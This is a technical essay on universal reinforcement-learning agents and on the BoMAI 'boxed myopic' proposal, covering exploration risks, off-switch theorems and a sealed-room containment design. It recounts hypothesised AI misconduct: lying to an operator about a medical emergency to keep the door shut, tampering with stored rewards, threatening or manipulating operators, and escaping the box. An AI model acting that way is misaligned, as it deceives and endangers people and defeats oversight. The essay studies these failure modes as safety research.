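BayesExp, which Lattimore designed, adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. It uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls slowly towards zero. The agent's $\varepsilon_t$-effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of its discount weight remains. At each decision, the agent calculates how much it could expect its beliefs about which environment it is in to change over that horizon. If the expected change is above $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step and checks again.

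A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for a whole $\varepsilon_t$-effective horizon before drawing again. It never calculates the value of information. If the rewards are lower than the drawn environment predicts, the agent corrects its beliefs. It may learn nothing from an environment that predicts too little reward, but it keeps some chance of drawing the true environment, and following the best policy for that one will reveal the better rewards.

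The discount weights set the length of each commitment. The table uses $\varepsilon_t=0.1$. The subgeometric weights, $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, are an example from Leike's thesis of discounting whose effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

| Weights | Commitment at step 100 | Commitment at step 10,000 | Price of survival at step 10,000 | Can a deterministic agent be weakly optimal? |
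|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | 45 | 45 | 19 | yes |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 230 | 230 | 99 | yes |
| Subgeometric | about 52 | about 466 | about 200 | yes |
| Quadratic | 900 | 90,000 | 10,000 | no |
| Near-harmonic | about $10^{20}$ | about $10^{40}$ | about 92,000 | no |

Even a geometric agent's commitments grow longer as the threshold falls. With $\gamma=0.99$ they last 459 steps at $\varepsilon_t=0.01$ and 688 at $\varepsilon_t=0.001$.

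BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age. Thompson sampling's expected gap from the best value goes to zero for any of these weights, but its commitment to each policy it draws keeps it from being strongly optimal. In the thesis's counterexample, the agent would do best to turn back after one exploratory step, but it takes a second because it is still following the policy it drew. With $\gamma=0.95$, it loses about 0.024 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

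Suppose an agent at a cliff gets a reward of 0.5 at every step if it stays put. It is 99% sure that jumping is fatal but thinks there is a 1% chance that it leads to heaven. AIXI values the jump at 0.01 and stays put forever, whatever its discount weights. BayesExp would learn about 0.08 bits from jumping, so it jumps as soon as its threshold falls below that figure. It ignores reward while exploring, so the table's figures for how much reward an agent would give up to survive don't affect its choice.

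A Thompson agent has a 1% chance of jumping each time it draws an environment, and a 50% chance of having jumped after 69 draws. If its threshold stays at 0.1, 69 draws take about 3,100 steps with $\gamma=0.95$ and about 15,900 with $\gamma=0.99$. With quadratic weights, the agent draws only at steps 1, 10, 100, ..., so it has about a 6% chance of jumping before step one million. This agent therefore survives longer with a longer horizon simply because it draws less often.

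### Exploring without a commitment

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that an agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality, which no deterministic agent can, by making some of its choices at random. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step, it follows each one with a probability proportional to what it expects to learn, up to a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$ for an expedition of $m$ steps. Otherwise it maximises expected reward.

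Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition, so it never commits to finishing one. For a three-step expedition the cap is 1/36, so the chance of deciding three times in a row to continue it is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues point out that the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would plummet repeatedly. Inq's total chance of exploring goes to zero while it still completes enough expeditions to learn, which makes it strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those with random events. The proof requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric weights, so it does not cover the subgeometric or quadratic agent.

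### Mistakes that an agent can undo

Low regret becomes possible again if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike's thesis compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy with one that behaves optimally all along. It calls an environment recoverable if the difference between their expected values at step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

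Recoverability depends on the discount weights as well as the environment. Suppose repairing a mistake always takes 100 steps without reward, and every other step gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent loses 63% of its value during a repair, regardless of its age, so the environment isn't recoverable even though the agent can undo every mistake. With subgeometric weights, the loss is 39% at step 10,000 and 5% at step one million. With quadratic weights, it is only 1% at step 10,000.

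The thesis proves that in a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected gap from the best value goes to zero also has sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per step goes to zero. This result applies to Thompson sampling. It requires discount weights that are positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Quadratic weights fail the last condition, so the agent might keep spending a constant fraction of its life exploring. The most useful horizon for such an agent seems to be one that grows slowly.

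Death makes an environment unrecoverable under any weights if a better policy would have kept the agent alive and earning reward. No policy can get any value from the death state, so the regret theorem doesn't cover an environment with a fatal action.

### Destroyed, or unable to be destroyed

Cohen and colleagues (2020) proved that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation from which some computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the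 real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to become unable to destroy itself.

The proof assumes that the environment offers no heaven, meaning that the agent's value doesn't keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Then another computable environment matches the agent's experience exactly but gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent tries the plan once more. A strongly optimal agent must do well there too. Since it never tries the plan again, it keeps getting less than the value of 1 available, which contradicts its optimality. So it must try every computable plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming up.

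Some of these plans are fatal. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The theorem covers any event, so it applies to an off switch. An agent that can reach its switch will eventually press it or lose the ability to. It will also eventually disable the switch or lose the ability to, and whichever it does first may rule out the other. Neither act is evidence of how much the agent values survival.

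The theorem holds for every discount function with a finite sum, since Cohen and colleagues assume nothing else about the weights. The argument covers plans of any length, so a short horizon does not protect an agent from long fatal plans. An agent with $\gamma=0.5$ would still eventually carry out a fatal thousand-step plan if the opportunity kept recurring.

The weights do affect whether the no-heaven assumption holds. In Hutter's reward stream of ever longer runs of ones and zeros, it fails for a geometric agent, whose value keeps returning almost to 1, and holds for a quadratic one. This is a weak loophole, though, because Cohen and colleagues say that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even when there is a heaven. (They describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike's thesis proves only the guarantee about its expected gap and leaves the weak form open.)

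The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a fixed lifetime, because the agent has no discount weight left after its last counted step and the definitions no longer apply. Such an agent may still die while exploring, but no long-run standard requires it to test every danger. The other way to avoid the theorem is to give up asymptotic optimality, as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it.

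They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring to the mentor. Its own reward-seeking actions can still kill it if it generalises badly.

Mentee was tested in a simulated grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a permanent trap, with a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The agents planned only six steps ahead with $\gamma=0.99$, and those six steps carry about 6% of the total discount weight. The experiment supports exploring under supervision, but it provides little evidence about exploring for a full effective horizon.

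### Keeping options open

Curiosity might also give an agent a reason to stay alive. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that universal agents seek power partly because they seek empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of its next $k$ actions can influence what happens. The death state has zero empowerment because nothing the agent does there makes a difference.

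Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a universal agent that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They write an estimate of its empowerment as

$$\text{estimated empowerment}=I-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)$$

Here $I$ is the information the outcome carries about the agent's actions. The sum measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions, $\zeta$, are from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, on average over possible histories. As the agent learns, the sum goes to zero and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment and therefore looks for situations that give it more control.

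The equation doesn't support that conclusion. When the sum goes to zero, the estimate becomes accurate, but $I$ needn't increase. If the best policy were to walk into a locked room and stay there, an agent that learned this policy would also bring the sum to zero and end up with very few options.

Hayashi and Takahashi use a constant discount factor for rewards and a separate number of steps, $k$, for empowerment, and do not link the two. A designer could also reward control explicitly. If an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ received a bonus of half an ordinary reward for every later step on which it still had options, the value it places on survival would rise from 99 to 148.5 ordinary rewards.

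### Learning values without a model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which, unlike the agents described so far, does not learn a model of its environment. It predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small constant probability $\tau$, it takes a random action instead.

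The main version of AIQI uses geometric discounting. Its fixed window of $H$ steps leaves out a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the discount weight, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the window must be at least 459 steps long to leave out no more than 1%. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of settings keeps the agent's value within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the long run. The proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its future returns, which depend on how the agent behaves.

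AIQI makes no exploratory commitments, but its constant rate $\tau$ of random actions leads to the same outcome as in the theorem about destruction. If a fatal plan of $k$ steps keeps becoming available, the agent has at least a $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^k$ chance of carrying it out each time, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With $\tau=0.01$ and four actions, one of them always fatal, random choices alone kill the agent after 400 steps on average. A more patient agent faces the same risk, which also lowers the value of survival. An agent with $\gamma=0.999$ that correctly predicted its own random actions would value survival at about 285 ordinary rewards instead of 999.

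## An agent that cares only about the current episode

If an agent resists shutdown because it cares about future reward, a designer could make it care about very little of the future. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) developed this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* for a variant of AIXI called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Their later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), refines the agent's starting beliefs and adds two variants.

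BoMAI runs in episodes of $m$ steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent maximises the expected sum of the rewards left in that episode:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<(i,j)})=\mathbb E_\nu^\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\Bigm|h_{<(i,j)}\Bigr]$$

These are fixed-lifetime weights that start afresh with every episode. Rewards in later episodes have weight 0.

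The computer and the operator are in a sealed room with one door. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

The agent can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the rewards it cares about. Gaining power outside the room can't increase those rewards. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious and present it as an exception to the thesis that agents with almost any goal tend to seek power.

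The argument depends on the room as well as the short horizon. If a capable agent had an internet connection and 100 steps left, it might be able to take control of its reward by step 50 and collect the maximum for the remaining 50. An appendix describes a room meant to prevent this. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford to build it.

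### Which rewards count

Even in a perfect room, BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could learn the wrong thing. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards are stored on a computer, so people can still alter them after the door opens.

An agent could believe that its reward for a given step is the number the operator entered, or that it is the number the computer's memory will contain a year later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's whole history equally well. But an agent that believes the second has a reason to influence the outside world, for example by tricking the operator into starting a process that later changes the stored rewards.

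Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent usually earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 50. If it believes that later tampering could change every stored reward to 1, it expects successful tampering to add another 50. The agent also has a reason to protect the computer after the episode, because destroying it would destroy the record. Its horizon still covers only this episode's rewards, but it cares what happens afterwards because, in its world-model, those rewards depend on later events.

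Averaging over hypotheses, as AIXI does, would make this problem worse. An agent that gave the memory hypothesis a probability of only 1% would still prefer a plan to tamper with the memory whenever the plan did not reduce its reward within the episode. BoMAI instead picks the most probable world-model at the start of each episode and plans only with that one, so a false model has no influence until it becomes the most probable.

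### Charging for memory

To keep such models from coming first, Cohen and colleagues chose a prior that penalises the use of memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with two stores of memory. While an episode is running, the program can use only $\ell$ cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited store, but it can't output observations or rewards. In the 2021 version, the starting weight of a program with $S$ internal states is

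$$w(\nu)\propto\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where $N_S$ is the number of programs with $S$ states. The term $\log_2 S$ is there because doubling the number of states gives a program as much extra room as one more memory cell.

Nothing gets in or out while the door is closed, so an accurate model can treat the outside world as unchanging during the episode. It can compute what happened outside once the episode ends, when its memory is no longer limited. But a model in which this episode's rewards depend on later tampering has to compute what the operator will do after leaving before it can output those rewards, so it must do this within the limited memory available during the episode.

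With $\beta=\tfrac12$, a false model that needs 100 more cells than an otherwise similar true one starts with a weight about $10^{30}$ times smaller. No evidence can change this ratio as long as the two models make the same predictions.

The penalty also slows learning. If an accurate model of the room uses 1,000 more cells than a crude one, the agent needs about 1,000 bits of evidence before it prefers the accurate model. With $\beta=\tfrac14$, it needs about 2,000 bits.

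A commenter on an early draft doubted that the theorem needed special treatment of memory. The commenter argued that a false model loses probability whenever it leads the agent to expect something that doesn't happen, so it can mislead the agent only finitely often. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen replied that he wanted the agent to become harmless without first having to try harmful plans.

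### What the theorems guarantee

An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to give up reward now for knowledge that would help in later ones. BoMAI's exploration therefore comes from a separate rule. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. The probability of such an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the amount the agent expects to learn from the episode about the world and about the mentor's policy.

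The results on intelligence assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that its initial uncertainty is finite (in technical terms, that the prior has finite entropy). The first theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2<\infty$$

The agent starts with a finite amount to learn, and each mentored episode is expected to reduce what remains. The probability of asking for help therefore goes to zero, though the number of requests need not be finite. For example, if the probability were $1/i$ in episode $i$, the sum of the squared probabilities would be finite, but the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million episodes and never stop entirely. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once the agent performs well enough, which gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

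Two more theorems show that the agent's predictions become accurate, both for what follows from its own policy and for what would follow from the mentor's. This leads to the main result on performance:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\bigl[V_\mu^{\text{BoMAI}}-V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}\bigr]\ge 0$$

In the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence, and they expect the agent to be vastly superhuman, but that is speculation. The theorem guarantees very little reward if the mentor is bad at the task.

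The safety theorem concerns "benign" world-models. In a benign model, an episode's rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The number the operator entered is such a feature. The theorem states that

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\bigl[\text{from some episode onward, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\bigr]=1$$

If the true model's starting weight is more than 100 times the combined weight of all models that need more memory, the proof gives 99% confidence that those models eventually stop ranking first. Nobody knows how much memory the true model needs, so the theorem alone isn't enough to choose $\beta$.

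It also rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. To see whether larger environments need more memory, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries and measured its widest layer. The width ranged from 8 for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24.

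This is weak evidence. An easier version of the same walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed a network width of only 400, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. Several of the networks also came from methods that learn which actions to take without modelling the environment. The assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room, and Cohen and colleagues say they found no existing data on that kind of comparison and don't claim to have settled the matter.

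David Krueger raised a problem with an earlier version of the assumption, which concerned computing time. The operator will imagine what happens after leaving the room, so a model that predicts the operator's behaviour may already have to simulate part of that future. Cohen replied that the operator wouldn't imagine everything that matters outside, so the model would still leave some of it out. The same question arises for memory, where Cohen's reply seems plausible for events the operator isn't thinking about, but less so for a plan the operator has just discussed with the agent.

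### The test choice inside the room

Suppose that episodes last 100 steps and that the agent has learned a benign model. If taking the bonus in the test choice ends the episode at step $s$, the agent gives up $100-s$ ordinary rewards, as with any fixed lifetime. This loss falls to 0 at the last step and returns to 99 when the next episode begins.

If an episode ends early, the agent loses the same amount of reward whether the operator has gone out for lunch or somebody has destroyed the computer, because it doesn't count reward from later episodes. If the operators plan to destroy the computer after step 100, the agent will not give up any reward to prevent it.

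Rewards in the room can't exceed 1, so an agent that usually earns 0.5 per step can never receive a bonus worth more than two ordinary rewards. It therefore won't end the episode early whenever more than two steps remain.

The agent also has a reason to guard against interruptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance after every step that the operator will leave. The last column of the table gives the most the agent would give up, in ordinary rewards, to make sure the operator stays until the end.

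| Step of the episode | Price of continuing, with no risk | Worth of removing a 1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 36.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 10.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (next episode) | 99 | 36.6 |

The agent can only output text, but it may be able to use that text to keep the operator in the room. The programmer Wei Dai gave an example in the discussion of the draft. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent says no, because a truthful answer would send the operator out of the room and reduce all the remaining rewards to 0. The agent's belief that reward stops when the door opens removes its incentive to pursue anything outside the room, but it also gives the agent an incentive to keep the door shut.

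Cohen accepted that the example limits BoMAI to tasks where the operator can turn success into a reward without leaving the room. Wei Dai also suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode at any time, and Cohen agreed that this reward could end the episode. The agent would then gain nothing by keeping the operator in the room after receiving the reward. It would still have a reason to keep the operator there until then, so it might lie to someone who would otherwise rush out without entering a reward.

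Restarting the weights makes BoMAI time-inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition, but this does no harm. The agent in one episode doesn't care what it will choose in the next, so it has no reason to restrict its later choices. Unlike the agent with fixed look-ahead, it also doesn't postpone a growing reward forever. If it can collect a reward of $(k-1)/k$ once, at a step $k$ of its choice, it waits until step 100 of the first episode and takes 0.99.

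### Before the limit

The safety theorem sets no limit on how many episodes pass before the agent settles on benign models. Until then, the agent could plan with a dangerous model in any finite number of episodes, and a single such episode might be a disaster. Wei Dai worried in particular about world-models that contain an intelligent being. Such a being could predict the operator accurately for a long time to gain the agent's trust, and then use its predictions to manipulate the agent. Much of that exchange concerned a prior that Cohen later replaced, but the new theorem also excludes such models only eventually.

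Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about the period before the limit are informal. They expect the agent to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, and think mentored episodes could easily teach it this. Since the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for that world. Cohen wrote that he suspects BoMAI is unambitious for its entire lifetime, and that he put "asymptotically" in the title because he had proved only the asymptotic result. This order of learning seems likely for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but the argument would be less reassuring for a system that had already been trained on a large part of the internet.

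BoMAI is too computationally demanding to run. To satisfy the first assumption, it would have to simulate the whole world many times, and to plan, it would have to search every possible sequence of actions in an episode. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and hope designers can carry its safety features over to practical systems, with fresh analysis.

### What leaves with the operator

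BoMAI's reward depends on what convinces the operator, which may not be true. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this the main weakness in practice, because people who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that deception inside the room isn't catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the arrangement until it works. For example, they could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. Wei Dai objected that the counterargument would also be optimised to sound good, so the operators would need an answer to that too, and would end up searching an exponentially growing tree of arguments by hand.

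In one of the 2021 variants, two agents do that search by arguing opposite sides of a question before the operator, a method called AI safety via debate. Both agents are in the room, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. So neither can gain by arranging for someone outside to settle the question in its favour, but they now share an interest in keeping the door shut.

Another commenter argued that the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator, since manipulation earns the same reward. The commenter also thought that safety really came from manipulation being easy, because an agent that found the operator hard to fool would have more reason to look for a way out of the room. Cohen disagreed, arguing that an agent in a secure room has nothing to gain outside it, however hard its task is. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator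 and can end the episode. Safety then depends on the room being secure, and the commenter didn't trust any room to hold a superintelligent system that might understand physics better than its builders.

The operator can still carry ideas out of the room. Wei Dai worried that the agent might earn high rewards by convincing the operator of a harmful worldview, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought such a catastrophe was unlikely because the agent would not be aiming for it, and most people devoted to an unusual cause don't manage to take over the world. His argument is a fair reply to the fear of deliberate conquest, but it is less convincing about accidents, since the agent would do nothing to avoid harmful side effects.

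The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than deception but not extremely dangerous, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and is able to refrain from acting on it, but they also accept that the operator might carry out the agent's plans unknowingly.

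### Tasks longer than an episode

BoMAI will not give up even 0.01 of reward in one episode for a gain of 100 in the next. It can propose an experiment, but it does not care about results that arrive after the door opens. One commenter gave the example of advice to build wind farms, which might look excellent during the episode. Years later, the farms might turn out to have killed birds and let pests multiply, but BoMAI would already have received its reward for the advice.

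Cohen's solution was to have people supply the long-term plan. A cancer researcher could ask the agent for a research proposal, go away to test it, and return for another episode knowing more. The researcher would become harder to fool with each attempt, so giving correct proposals should eventually become the easiest way for the agent to convince them. This could work where tests are quick and failures harmless, but it would not help with a plan that can be seriously tested only once.

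Another variant in the 2021 paper lets later events affect the agent's score without giving it a reason to influence them. At the end of each episode, the operator states how probable some event is, and the agent tries to make that estimate accurate. The agent learns which events happened from a log, but its model predicts the log as a sequence that its actions can't change, so it has no reason to tamper with the log. Cohen and colleagues still keep this agent in the box, because otherwise it could gain by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

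Designers could also make the episodes longer and, as Wei Dai suggested, let several people into the room. Episodes of 10,000 steps would allow much longer tasks, but they would also give the agent more time to influence the people inside. At the first step, the agent would give up as many as 9,999 ordinary rewards to keep the door closed.
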